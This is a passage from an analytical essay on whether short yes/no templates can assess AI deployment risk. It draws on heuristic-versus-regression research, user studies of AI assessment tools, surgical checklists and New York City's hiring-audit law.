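Because random numbers may not resemble real data, Şimşek looked for the three structures in 51 datasets from fields including medicine, business, sport and ecology. Each dataset had 12 to 601 objects and 3 to 21 attributes. Şimşek analysed each dataset twice, once with the original values and once with every numeric attribute split at the median into a yes/no attribute.

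The benchmark was a regularised linear rule, which limits large weights that the data support only weakly. It was always tested on pairs of objects that had not been used to set its weights. The lexicographic rule used the same attribute directions and order as the linear rule, but considered only the first attribute on which the two objects differed.

| Average across the 51 datasets | Yes/no data | Numeric data |
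|---|---|---|
| Pairs with dominance | 51% | 25% |
| Pairs with cumulative dominance | 87% | 58% |
| Pairs where the first difference agrees with the linear rule | 93% | 83% |
| Accuracy of the linear rule | 74% | 79% |
| Lexicographic accuracy, as a share of the linear rule's | 97.6% | 93.5% |
| The same share in the worst dataset | 78.9% | 51.4% |

Strictly noncompensatory weights were uncommon. On average, 17% of the linear rules fitted to yes/no data had them, and in 32 of the 51 datasets almost none did. Even so, the first attribute on which two options differed favored the same option as the full sum in 93% of pairs. Later attributes could have reversed that decision, but usually too few of them favored the other option. Cumulative dominance explained much of this agreement. Someone who followed it where it existed and tossed a coin everywhere else would have reached 98.3% of the linear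 rule's accuracy on yes/no data.

The percentages overstate how well the lexicographic rule did, because a coin toss gets about half of all pairs right. On yes/no data, the linear rule was 74% accurate and the lexicographic rule achieved 97.6% of that, or about 72%. It therefore kept 22 points of the linear rule's 24-point advantage over guessing, or roughly 93%. On numeric data it kept about 82%. In the worst numeric dataset it did no better than guessing. It achieved 51.4% of the linear rule's accuracy there, and the linear rule was never more than 98% accurate, so the lexicographic rule was right at most 50.4% of the time.

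Şimşek's study tested what a simple rule could achieve with the right directions and the right order, which came from a full regression. Şimşek therefore claims only that simple rules can imitate the linear model in most natural environments, not that any particular rule does. People writing an AI template have no such regression, and if their order is wrong, the figures in the table don't apply to their template.

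### Why ignoring information can improve a prediction

The simple rule has at best tied with the linear one so far, but in some tests it does better. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) reviews 20 studies by Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein that compared multiple regression, the standard method for estimating weights, with two simple rules: tallying and take-the-best, a lexicographic rule that orders cues by how often each one points the right way. Regression fitted the cases used to estimate its weights better than either simple rule did. On new cases, both simple rules beat regression on average, even though take-the-best used only 2.4 cues per decision, against 7.7 for regression. Experienced decision theorists who were asked to predict the result beforehand typically expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression, and none expected it to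 win.

The explanation comes from statistics. A model's expected error on new cases has three parts:

total error = (bias)² + variance + noise.

If we fit the same model many times, each time to a fresh sample of cases, bias is the gap between the truth and the average of the fitted models. Variance measures how far the individual fits scatter around that average. Noise is whatever no model could predict. A model that makes strong assumptions will be wrong in the same way every time, which is bias. A flexible model will be right on average, but any single fit may be far off because it reflects chance features of its sample.

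Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate the trade-off with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They drew samples of 30 days and fitted curves of increasing flexibility, from a straight line to a polynomial of degree 12, which can bend many times. The most flexible curve always fitted the 30 days best, but a curve of degree 4 predicted the other days best. In an artificial version, they generated the temperatures from a curve of degree 3, and a curve of degree 2 predicted better than one of degree 10. Only the degree-10 curve could take the right shape, but with 30 noisy observations, its tendency to follow the noise caused more error than the degree-2 curve's wrong shape.

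The same arithmetic applies to the weights in a template. Suppose the best weight for a question is 2, and a tally gives it 1. The tally's squared bias is 1 and its variance is 0, however much data there is. If a designer estimates the weight from *n* past deployments, the estimate is unbiased but has a variance of, say, 40/*n*. With 10 deployments the variance is 4, four times the tally's error. With 40 the two methods tie, and with 400 the variance is 0.1, a tenth of the tally's error. A form with seven questions has seven weights to estimate, and each adds variance.

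Even ranking the questions takes data. Suppose 60% of dangerous deployments get a yes on irreversible harm and 50% get a yes on loss of control, while the two questions do equally well on harmless deployments. If a designer has records of 10 accidents and ranks the questions by how many accidents each one flagged, the chance of ranking them in the wrong order is about one in three. With 100 accidents, it is about one in 13.

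For this reason, a favourable structure is not enough. Gigerenzer and Brighton built an artificial environment with noncompensatory, uncorrelated cues, in which take-the-best has no bias. It still lost to a variant that orders the cues more carefully, recalculating each cue's value among the cases that earlier cues left undecided. In another artificial environment, take-the-best won. Variance explained the difference in both cases. The proofs about dominance and weights assume that the cues are already in the correct order and do not cover how to learn that order.

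### How few cases are few

According to early work that Gigerenzer and Brighton cite, tallying does well when the cues explain no more than half of the variation in the outcome, there are at most ten cases per cue, and the cues are correlated. For a seven-question form, ten cases per cue means 70 deployments with recorded outcomes. If 5% of deployments are dangerous, those 70 would include three or four dangerous ones.

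Şimşek and Buckmann (2015), in *Learning From Small Samples*, measured the effect of sample size in 63 datasets by adding training cases one pair at a time. With very few pairs, tallying was generally the most accurate of the six methods they tried. Once the methods had learned from half of the objects in each dataset, the ranking had turned over:

| Method, trained on half of the objects | Average accuracy |
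|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 74.7% |
| Decision tree learned by computer | 74.6% |
| Take-the-best | 74.3% |
| One cue alone | 73.4% |
| Tallying | 72.5% |

All the methods are within about two percentage points of each other. Using a single well-chosen cue loses 1.3 points compared with logistic regression, which is a strong result for short forms. But tallying, the best method for beginners, is now the worst, and more data won't close the gap because a tally has no weights to improve.

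Şimşek and Buckmann also calculated how fast a person can learn which way a cue points, and found that progress is quick at first and then slows. If a cue is right 70% of the time, a person who has seen one informative pair and assumes the cue will keep pointing that way decides correctly 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). This rises to 61% after three such pairs and 63% after five, where the maximum possible is 70%.

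A pair is informative when its two objects differ on both the cue and the criterion. Almost any pair of houses differs in price, but a pair of AI deployments can be informative only if one caused serious harm and the other did not. In the previous section's invented example, 5% of deployments are dangerous, and the answer to a question is yes for 60% of those and 20% of the rest. Only about one random pair in 19 is then informative. A regulator could learn from a handful of informative pairs whether a yes signals more or less danger, but might have to follow 100 pairs of deployments to find five such pairs.

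An example from business is closer to a template because it sorts customers one by one instead of comparing them in pairs. Retailers need to know which customers have stopped buying. *The bias bias* (Brighton and Gigerenzer, 2015) describes a test by Wübben and Wangenheim that compared two ways of identifying them. One was a statistical model that estimates how often customers buy and when they drop out. The other was a rule with a single number, which classifies customers as inactive if they have bought nothing for a fixed period, such as nine months. The researchers gave the model 40 weeks of transactions and checked the predictions against the next 40 weeks. The model correctly classified 75% of clothing customers, 74% of airline customers and 77% of music customers. The simple rule correctly classified 83%, 77% and 77%.

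Experienced managers set the cut-offs in that rule after years of watching customers leave and return. Designers of AI templates can write a rule of the same form, but few of them have seen enough deployments go wrong to know where to set the cut-offs.

### Discarding information or down-weighting it

Gigerenzer and Brighton argue from these results that in a less-is-more environment, people would gain nothing from a complex strategy even if thinking took no effort. They therefore reject the idea that people who use simple rules accept some loss of accuracy only to save effort.

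Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, accept the experiments but dispute the conclusion. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is what a model assumes before any data are added, and a strong prior takes a lot of data to shift. They built a model with the prior that every cue points in its expected direction and every weight is close to zero. As the prior gets stronger, all the weights shrink and their ratios approach 1. A paired comparison depends only on the ratios, so in the limit of an infinitely strong prior, the model makes the same decisions as a tally. With a very weak prior, it behaves like ordinary regression with the directions fixed. A second model matches take-the-best in the same way, using a prior that reduces the influence of correlations between cues.

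Tallying and regression are thus the two ends of one scale. To find where on the scale predictions are best, Parpart and colleagues tested the first model on the 20 datasets earlier used to argue for simple rules, with 10, 20 and 115 training pairs. The best setting lay between the ends in every dataset and at every sample size. The second model also did best with a prior of medium strength. They conclude that simple rules succeed because their strong assumptions happen to suit the environment. Discarding information was never the best policy, since a model that used all of it but gave it less weight did better.

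In one of their side results, ordinary regression beat tallying when the models were given the direction of each cue from the start. Much of tallying's advantage in earlier tests had come from regression estimating some directions backwards. The designers of an AI form usually know the directions; for example, they know that irreversible harm makes a deployment less safe. If they have outcome data to fit a model, they should therefore expect less benefit from equal weights than the 20 studies suggest.

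The two camps also disagree about when complex models catch up. In tests on city populations by Chater and colleagues, take-the-best matched or beat a neural network and other complex methods until the training sample exceeded 40% of the cities, and then fell behind. Gigerenzer and Brighton reply that those tests scored the models partly on cities they had already seen, which rewards memorising, and that take-the-best stays ahead at every sample size when all the test cities are new. Parpart and colleagues found that regression overtook take-the-best on house prices between 20 and 100 training pairs. The test pairs were new but came from the same 22 houses as the training pairs, which may also favour the more flexible method. Şimşek and Buckmann used different objects for training and testing, and found that logistic regression beat take-the-best by 0.4 points, too little to support either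 side's stronger claims.

*Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) tries to reconcile the camps. It proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent that is unsure how reliable its own evidence is should stop after a limited number of good cues. Under stronger assumptions, the agent makes the same decisions as take-the-best. The accompanying experiment varied how long seven language models reasoned about a question. When the reliability of the evidence was doubtful, as in one-off forecasts and open-ended dilemmas, longer reasoning cut accuracy by about 17 percentage points, though the two weakest models showed no such loss. The theorem fits the situation of someone filling in an AI form fairly well. The experiment is only indirect evidence about people answering more questions, because it tested machines thinking for longer.

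For the writers of a first template, the dispute matters less than it seems. In Parpart and colleagues' first model, a designer with no outcome data has only the prior, which treats every question alike, so the decisions match those of a tally however strong the prior is. The middle of the scale becomes useful only when records of good and bad deployments start to come in, and even then the designers have to choose the prior's strength before they know which setting will work best. The Bayesian argument then implies that the publisher of a form should keep collecting outcomes and move the weights part of the way towards what those outcomes indicate. This need not make the form longer or change how the owner of the letting agency fills it in, because a spreadsheet can apply seven uneven weights to the same seven boxes, and only the result would differ.

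### A weak benchmark and an easier task

The linear rule that the simple rules imitate so well was right only about three times in four. Matching it is little achievement where that accuracy is too low, as it would be for gas leaks. The noise term in the error formula sets a limit that no method using the same cues can beat. The usual reply, that uncertain environments allow nothing better, therefore holds only for those methods.

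A fuller assessment of an AI system, however, uses more cues. An assessor visiting the letting agency could run 200 old messages from tenants through the assistant, including every one that mentioned gas, and count how many it filed wrongly. No weighting of the seven answers can recover that number. Şimşek's results therefore support only the claim that a simple way of combining a fixed set of answers loses little. Templates also need the seven answers to be enough, and datasets that come with their attributes already chosen can't settle whether they are.

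The task also differs. A template has to find a few dangerous deployments among many harmless ones. Picking the more dangerous of two is easier, and success at it can be misleading. The validity of a cue is

*v* = *R* / (*R* + *W*),

where *R* is the number of pairs in which the cue points to the right object, *W* is the number in which it points to the wrong one, and pairs on which the cue doesn't differ are left out. Take again a question that gets a yes for 60% of dangerous deployments and 20% of harmless ones. In a pair with one of each, the dangerous one alone has the yes with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the harmless one alone with probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The validity is 0.48/0.56, or 86%. Put the same question to 1,000 deployments of which 50 are dangerous, and it flags 30 dangerous and 190 harmless ones. Only 14% of the flags are correct, and 20 dangerous deployments pass.

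The studies of paired comparison also treat every mistake as equally serious, because confusing two houses is equally bad in either direction. Applied to the invented figures in the first section's table, this scoring leads to the absurd conclusion that it is best to have no template. Letting every deployment go ahead is right in 95% of cases, compared with 90% for the expert's fuller assessment and 64% for the short template.

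The heart-attack trees sort patients one at a time, so simple rules evidently can work for rare, high-stakes cases as well as for comparing pairs. But researchers checked those trees against patients' outcomes, and results from the 51 datasets can't replace such a check for an AI form.

### Knowing which rule to use

The choice of rule determines whether the certificate reader or the refund system is rated more dangerous. A lexicographic form and a tally rank the two in opposite orders, though both rules are simple, quick to apply and respectable. *Heuristic and linear models of judgment* (Hogarth and Karelaia, 2007) describes the general trade-off. Linear models demand a lot of the person using them, while heuristics are easy to use but require knowledge, or what the paper calls "maps", of when to use which one.

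A printed template moves this burden from the deployer to the publisher, who picks the rule once for everybody. That is a real advantage, since the owner of the letting agency has no means of telling whether her environment has noncompensatory weights. It also means that if the publisher has misjudged the environment, thousands of deployers will repeat the mistake without any sign that something is wrong. To justify a short rule, the publisher would have to establish that the deployments it sorts meet these conditions:

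1. The questions cover the main causes of serious harm. If repair assistants go wrong mostly because the model misunderstands what tenants write, and no question touches on that, then every way of combining the answers fails alike.
2. A yes points towards danger in nearly all cases. Dominance and tallying both depend on this, and a single question that points the wrong way can undo several good ones.
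3. The answers mostly agree with each other, or else the designers can rank the questions by importance with some confidence. When the answers conflict and the ranking is a guess, neither a tally nor a lexicographic rule has any guarantee behind it.
4. The dangers roughly add up. Cumulative dominance and noncompensatory weights guarantee agreement with a weighted sum, and a weighted sum can itself be wrong. If free replies are harmless alone, and gas reports are harmless while a person reads them, but the two together can kill, the form needs a question about the combination.
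5. Recorded outcomes are scarce, at no more than about ten per question. Beyond that, the designers should test whether uneven weights predict better, and discarding the information becomes harder to defend.
6. Someone has set the cut-off or the exits according to the cost of a miss and of a false alarm, and has counted hits, misses and false alarms separately on cases that played no part in designing the form.
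7. The deployments that the form sorts resemble those from which the designers drew their questions and their ranking, and go on doing so while the form is in use.

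## Whether non-experts decide better with short tools

The conditions just listed concern the publisher's choice of questions and rule, and take the deployer's answers as given. The argument for short templates also depends on its third premise, that non-experts can answer the questions correctly, and its fourth, that they would decide worse without the form. Several research teams have tested similar claims about how people behave.

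The difficulty in reading these experiments is that "the tool worked" can mean any of five things:

- **Understanding:** users grasp what a system does and put it in the right category.
- **Speed:** they finish sooner.
- **Agreement:** two people who assess the same system reach the same result.
- **Harms noticed:** they think of more ways in which the system could hurt someone.
- **Accidents avoided:** fewer people come to harm once the tool is in use.

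Only the last of these is a template's purpose. The owner of the letting agency could read a clear summary of her assistant, finish in five minutes and agree with her colleague that the assistant is harmless, but a gas leak could still end up in the queue for routine boiler repairs.

### Understanding and speed

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025), the largest of the experiments, tested a card that describes in plain terms an AI system's purpose, its risk level under the EU AI Act, its data, its benefits, and its risks with the measures taken against them. The 235 participants, all in the United States, were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts, and 105 members of the public whose age, sex and race matched the census. Each participant read a card about one supermarket system and a full report about another. One system recognised customers' faces at the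 checkout and the other read number plates in the car park. After each document, the participant wrote an email arguing for or against the system. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

| Group | Score with report | Score with card | Time with report | Time with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
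| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

Across all groups, the average score was 3.33 with the card and 2.12 with the report, which is a large effect. Members of the public who had the card even outscored compliance experts who had the report. The card also saved time.

An email got a 5 if it was specific to the system, made a clear recommendation and drew on varied arguments about risks, data, benefits and mitigations. Participants could recommend or reject either system, and the raters did not judge whether they had made the right choice. The card also has much the same headings as the scoring guide, which may have given its readers an advantage. The experiment therefore measured speed and one kind of understanding, the ability to find information and use it in an argument.

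The study also tested people who were reading an assessment, whereas a template asks people to produce one. Someone had already worked out the risks of the face-recognition checkout that were printed on the card. The letting agent has to decide for herself, at question 2, how much freedom her assistant has. Some participants found the card too simple for a complex decision, and Bogucka and colleagues do not regard cards as a replacement for detailed reports.

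### Putting systems in the right category

*Enhancing AI Systems Classification Framework* (Hanif, 2023), a master's thesis from Delft, tested a task closer to the template's own. Hanif turned a draft of the EU AI Act into a decision tree with up to 20 yes/no questions per path, then asked 16 people to classify AI systems both with the tree and with only the articles of the draft law. Seven were lawyers, and the other nine had mostly technical backgrounds, such as data science, so they knew more about AI than the average letting agent.

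Four of the systems had what Hanif considered an obvious right answer. Eight people classified each of them without the tree and the other eight with it, which makes 32 judgements per method. The number of correct ones rose from 21 to 23, or from 65.6% to 71.9%. The details are less encouraging:

| System | Right level | Correct without tree (of 8) | Correct with tree (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies political protesters at a distance | Prohibited | 8 | 7 |
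| Recognises patients' emotions | High risk | 4 | 3 |
| Converses with people in place of a human | Limited risk | 4 | 7 |
| Filters spam | Minimal risk | 5 | 6 |

All of the improvement came from the two less dangerous systems, and the tree's users did slightly worse on the two more dangerous ones. Among people without legal training, three of the four who worked from the law recognised the emotion reader as high-risk, but only one of the five who used the tree did. Lawyers did better with the tree, which led two of three to the right answer, compared with one of four who worked from the law. In groups this small, a single different answer changes the rate by 20 points or more, so chance could easily have produced the whole pattern.

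The tree's design suggests that this result was not all chance. Its first question asks whether the system could cause significant harm to fundamental rights or the values of the European Union. Anyone who answers no skips every question about prohibited and high-risk uses, so the system can be rated limited risk at most. In the earlier three-question trees, a similar "go ahead" exit at the first question produced the most misses. Several participants answered no for software that reads patients' emotions because they reasoned that it exists to help patients, so they never reached the questions that would have led to a higher rating.

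Another problem with that first question is that the user has to make the prediction the form is supposed to make, rather than report something she can see. Only some of the Australian questions have this problem. Anyone can see whether an assistant handles tenants' names and addresses. But whether the harm from a wrong decision would be hard to reverse depends on which decision the owner has in mind, and if she is thinking about double-booked plumbers, she will truthfully answer no. The third premise is therefore more likely to hold for questions about visible facts than for questions that require a prediction.

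All seven lawyers took longer with the tree, but seven of the nine other participants were faster. Three of the lawyers had needed only about 60 to 90 seconds to classify their systems from memory of the Act, and answering the tree's questions took them longer. Overall, the median time fell from 365 seconds to 268, but the mean rose from 382 to about 413, partly because one lawyer spent 26 minutes on the tree.

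### Agreement between users

If two letting agencies buy the same assistant and use it in the same way, they should get the same recommendation. Hanif measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. For the four obvious systems, alpha rose from 0.32 to 0.44 with the tree. It rose from 0.27 to 0.45 among people without legal training but fell from 0.51 to 0.43 among lawyers.

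For four borderline systems, alpha fell from 0.23 to 0.09, and for people without legal training it ended just below zero. One of these systems was a social robot that records the behaviour of children with autism to assist their treatment. Participants who worked from the law mostly called it high-risk, because the children are vulnerable but the purpose is to help them. With the tree, most answers were split between prohibited and limited risk. People who saw a threat to fundamental rights in the first question went on to a question about exploiting vulnerable groups, where many classified the robot as prohibited. People who saw no threat skipped the high-risk level.

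A small difference of opinion at an early question in a decision tree may put two people at opposite ends of the scale, because the tree doesn't let them weigh considerations against each other and settle on a middle rating, as readers of the whole law can. Deployers most need guidance on borderline systems, and the thesis gives at least some reason to worry that a tree that works on textbook examples can make matters worse for those systems. High agreement would not prove much either, since a form that sent every deployment to review would produce perfect agreement.

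### Noticing harms

The first section suggested that a form may be worth filling in just because it reminds the owner of risks such as gas leaks. The results here are more favourable, though a form alone seems to do little.

Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, spent about 22 hours observing a technology organisation whose governance team had written templates for "responsible AI" (RAI). The data scientists largely ignored them. One filled in only the part about data sources, which she needed for her own work, and skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another team completed the templates afterwards, only to show clients that it had complied.

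The researchers then tried to make sceptical developers care. They used a language model to write short stories about harm from the developer's own kind of system, meant to be concrete, severe and surprising. In their opening example, software that schedules lift repairs learns that hardly anyone uses the accessible lift, keeps postponing its maintenance and eventually leaves a disabled employee trapped for hours. To test the stories, 29 practitioners worked through two parts of Microsoft's assessment guide for their own projects. Everyone did the first part without stories. For the second, some read these "sticky" stories and others read plain ones that the same model wrote from a simple prompt.

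| Stories shown in the second part | Time, first part | Time, second part | Harms listed, second part | New categories of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7.5 min | 8.3 min | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| Sticky | 5.4 min | 16.6 min | 2.31 | 1.38 |

In the first part, when participants had only the template's questions, six of the 29 left the section on harms blank, though they build AI systems for a living and were writing about their own projects. One participant who worked on code generation dismissed the subject at first, but after reading the stories he conceded that his system might work poorly for programmers whose code was not in English. Five participants who already cared about the subject gained little from the stories.

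The experiment has limits, most of which Nahar and colleagues acknowledge. Participants always read the stories second, after they had had some practice, although this was equally true of the plain stories. A longer list of harms is not necessarily better, and the sticky stories were slightly less relevant to the systems they described. Two months later the team wrote to 25 participants, and nine replied. The six who had read sticky stories described concrete changes such as stricter data labelling, but people who had changed nothing may not have replied.

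Bogucka and colleagues counted a saving of one or two minutes as a success, while Nahar and colleagues counted eleven extra minutes as one. Both can be right, because saving time is good when the risks are already on the page but bad when users still have to think of them, as they do with a template. A ten-minute completion time is a reason to expect people to fill in a form, but it isn't evidence that they will fill it in well.

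Groups can also get help from AI itself. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, ran ten workshops with 54 people. Half the workshops used an AI tool that offered hints, grouped ideas and looked up past incidents. For a chatbot companion, teams with the tool produced 48% more ideas, and outside raters scored these as more plausible and the proposed remedies as more effective. But the number of risks rose only 20%, from 80 to 96, while the number of benefits more than doubled, from 29 to 68. For a system that helps allocate kidneys for transplant, teams found 46 risks with the tool and 42 without, and the quality hardly changed. The tool helped most with the chatbot, a familiar product that many people could have discussed unaided.

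After the chatbot workshops, people who had used the tool were also more confident that they could carry out a risk assessment (3.80 out of 5, against 3.03) and more willing to use the chatbot or recommend it to a friend (2.74 against 1.97). One said the risks no longer seemed unmanageable. That may be the right conclusion to draw from a list of good remedies, or it may be false comfort, since the teams had only written the remedies down. A letting agent who checks less because filling in a form was reassuring could be worse off than one who never saw the form.

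*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) tests a tool that takes a description of a product and lists past AI incidents that might be relevant to it, with scenarios and suggested remedies. The 21 participants, all familiar with AI, rated their own plans for assessing risk before and after using the tool, and the ratings rose on all 11 dimensions, including completeness and confidence. The study had no control group, and people who have just spent an hour or more on a plan will usually think it has improved.

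### What the AI experiments leave open

None of these five studies measured whether the tools prevented accidents. Participants assessed invented systems or their own projects in one or two sittings, and nobody tracked the systems in use afterward to count the people harmed.

The studies also provide little evidence on the fourth premise, because none compared a short tool with unaided judgement. Bogucka and colleagues compared a card with a full report, and Hanif compared a tree with the text of a law. Most small firms would read neither the report nor the law, and without a short tool they would rely on their own judgement. Nahar and colleagues came closest to making this comparison, since they watched people use a bare template, but they had no group that assessed its projects without one.

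### Where researchers did count outcomes

Other fields have tested short tools against real outcomes. The best-known example is the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical safety checklist, which the surgical team reads aloud in three parts: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared about 3,700 patients in eight hospitals around the world before the checklist was introduced with about 4,000 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of serious complications fell from 11% to 7%. Teams also carried out all six of the basic safety steps measured, such as giving antibiotics on time and counting the sponges, for 57% of patients, up from 34%. This makes it more believable that the checklist caused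 at least part of the improvement.

Ontario then introduced surgical checklists across the province. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals during the three months before and three months after each hospital adopted a checklist. Deaths within 30 days went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The data are consistent with a modest fall in deaths but rule out anything close to the halving at the eight hospitals.

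Ontario's result has two plausible explanations, and both matter for AI forms. One is that Ontario's patients were already at lower risk, which left less for a checklist to prevent. The other is that many teams may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks. The province required hospitals to report their compliance publicly, and they reported very high figures. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, argued in an editorial published alongside the study that the checklist had probably failed because teams had not really used it. A Norwegian trial supports the view that the checklist can work when teams do use it. Haugen and colleagues randomised the order in which surgical units at two hospitals adopted the WHO checklist, and reported in 2015 that complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%.

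The people in these studies were experts who had forgotten a step or never got round to it. Drexler, Fischer and Schoar (2014), in *Keeping It Simple*, studied people more like the owner of the letting agency. They randomly divided about 1,200 small-business owners in the Dominican Republic, all clients of a microfinance bank, into three groups. One took a standard accounting course, one learned simple rules of thumb, and one had no training. A typical rule was to keep business and household money in separate drawers, and to leave a written note whenever cash moved between them.

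The standard course had no significant effect. Owners who learned the rules of thumb were more likely to keep accounts and to separate business money from personal money, and they reported higher sales in bad weeks. The benefits were largest for those who started with the weakest skills. The trial compared the rules of thumb with both a fuller course and no course, the same two comparisons used in the argument for short templates, and the rules of thumb did better than both. However, the trial measured bookkeeping and income in a setting where no one's safety was at stake.

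The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme is closer to AI in subject. It asks organisations to adopt five technical controls: firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, access limits, and protection against malicious software. At the basic level, an organisation answers a questionnaire about these controls and a certification body checks the answers. In 2015, researchers at Lancaster University analysed how attacks exploiting 200 known vulnerabilities with widely available tools would affect small firms' networks. They concluded that the five controls would wholly or partly block nearly all of the attacks. This was a prediction by experts, who assumed that the controls were properly in place.

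The British government also reports that organisations with the controls make 92% fewer claims on cyber insurance. This is closer to a measure of accidents avoided than anything in the AI studies, but it doesn't come from a trial. Firms that seek a certificate probably take more care over security anyway, and insurers may give them different policies. The controls themselves could therefore reduce claims by much less than 92%, though a smaller reduction could still be worthwhile.

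### What these settings share

In all three fields, the designers knew the hazards before they wrote the tool. Surgeons know that infections follow when antibiotics are given late, and security specialists know that attackers exploit outdated software. The hazards are also common. About one patient in nine had a serious complication in the first phase of the 2009 study, so the researchers could see within months whether the checklist worked.

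The tools also give people steps to follow. Someone can ask a patient's name, put cash in a separate drawer or install an update without understanding infection, accounting theory or malicious code. None of the tools requires its user to estimate how dangerous a particular case is, and everyone follows the same steps either way. The Australian form instead sorts deployments and leaves the protective steps to a later conversation.

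Some parts of an AI template could resemble a surgical checklist. For example, the letting agent can follow the instruction "Send every message that mentions gas to a member of staff", and people in her trade understand the hazard it addresses far better than AI developers do. Evidence from surgery and small business gives some support to items like this, but almost none to questions such as whether a system would be hard for people to control, where the hazard may be new and the answer is a matter of judgement. Ontario's experience applies to both kinds, since even a good item doesn't protect anyone if the person filling in the form treats it as paperwork.

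### Answers shaped by the wish to avoid scrutiny

The wrong answers discussed so far were honest mistakes. But deployers also have a reason to prefer a no on a template, because a yes usually means delay or expense. Murphy and Matthews (2026) point out in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* that teams inside companies have strong incentives to describe risks as manageable, because a higher rating can delay a launch or require spending on controls.

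Even mild shading of answers can make a form miss many more dangerous deployments. The earlier tallying example had seven questions and a cut-off of three. If deployers answer no to a random quarter of the questions whose true answer is yes, the form catches 34 of the 50 dangerous deployments instead of 45. False alarms fall from 141 to 70. The publisher would see reviews drop from 186 to 104 and could easily conclude that deployments had become safer.

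An any-yes rule withstands this random shading much better, losing less than one hit, because a dangerous deployment usually gets several more yeses than the one the rule requires. But someone deliberately avoiding a review won't change answers at random. They will change as many as it takes, starting with the vaguest questions.

A New York City law depends on such answers. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission a yearly audit for racial and gender bias, publish it, and tell applicants about the tool. The law covers software that "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion, which the city's rules define as relying on the software's score alone, giving the score more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have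 different duties. Each employer decides for itself which description fits, and one that says it gives the score the same weight as an interview is outside the law.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for employers' audits and notices as if they were applying for jobs. Of the 391 employers they checked, 18 had published an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Some of these employers had no vacancies covered by the law at the time. Consumer Reports' *New Research* gives figures for the 267 that had open jobs in the city's jurisdiction, of which 14 had an audit and 12 had a notice. By either count, about 5% of employers had published an audit.

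Wright and colleagues are careful not to conclude from this that 95% of employers broke the law. An employer with no published audit may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, may have decided that it isn't covered, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have put the audit somewhere the students didn't look. It may also have done the audit, disliked the result and kept it private. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, so researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that fail to. The paper's title refers to this problem. The law may also have worked by deterrence, since Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers avoided the tools altogether.

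The published audits may not be representative. Regulators in the United States often use a rule of thumb that each group's hiring rate should be at least 80% of the most successful group's rate. If half of the male applicants get through, at least 40% of the women should. Nearly all of the audits that the students found reported ratios above 80%, although the law sets no minimum. Perhaps most hiring tools meet that standard. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may also explain the high ratios, because a company with a bad result has good reasons not to publish it. They calculate that the fines come to at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case built on a published audit could cost far more.

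The New York State Comptroller later audited the city's enforcement of the hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a summary by a technology vendor, reports that city officials had examined the published audits of 32 companies and flagged one problem, while the state's auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. It also reports that the city had received two complaints in two years, and that only three of the auditors' 12 test calls to the city's telephone line about the law reached the right place.

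Those 32 companies had published something. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, as reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Complaints were unlikely to reveal these violations, because applicants can't complain about software they don't know exists. The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including more proactive reviews. But it oversees its own agencies in a similar way. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes another state audit, which raised concerns that the city carries out some AI risk assessments only on a "consultative or voluntary basis" and relies on agencies to report which AI tools they use.

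The Australian form is voluntary and stays in the letting agency's own files, so the owner has no reason to mislead a regulator when she fills it in. But she may already have paid for a year's subscription to the assistant, which would give her a reason to want a favourable answer. The wording of Question 2 makes that easy, because she can tell herself that her Friday glance at ten replies is "meaningful" oversight. The word "substantially" gave employers in New York similar latitude.

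Better questions would help. Murphy and Matthews propose replacing estimates of likelihood and impact with 64 factors that someone can document or verify, such as whether anyone has tested the system for bias. That is too many for a short template, but the same principle works for seven questions. Question 2 could ask for the name of the person who will read each reply before it goes to the tenant. The owner would find that harder to fudge, and a landlord or an inspector could check it in an afternoon by asking that person. However, they could do so only if they knew that the agency was using an assistant. A template that people outside the firm rely on therefore needs a register of deployments that doesn't leave each deployer to decide whether it belongs there.

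## How to test a template when accidents are few

A register of deployments would also let a publisher check whether its form sorts them correctly. The user studies in the previous section looked at what people do with a form. They didn't test whether its recommendations turn out to be right, which is hard to do when serious accidents are rare. Avalanche researchers have argued in print for years over the same problem, in a case that also involves seven yes/no questions.

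### A card for amateur skiers

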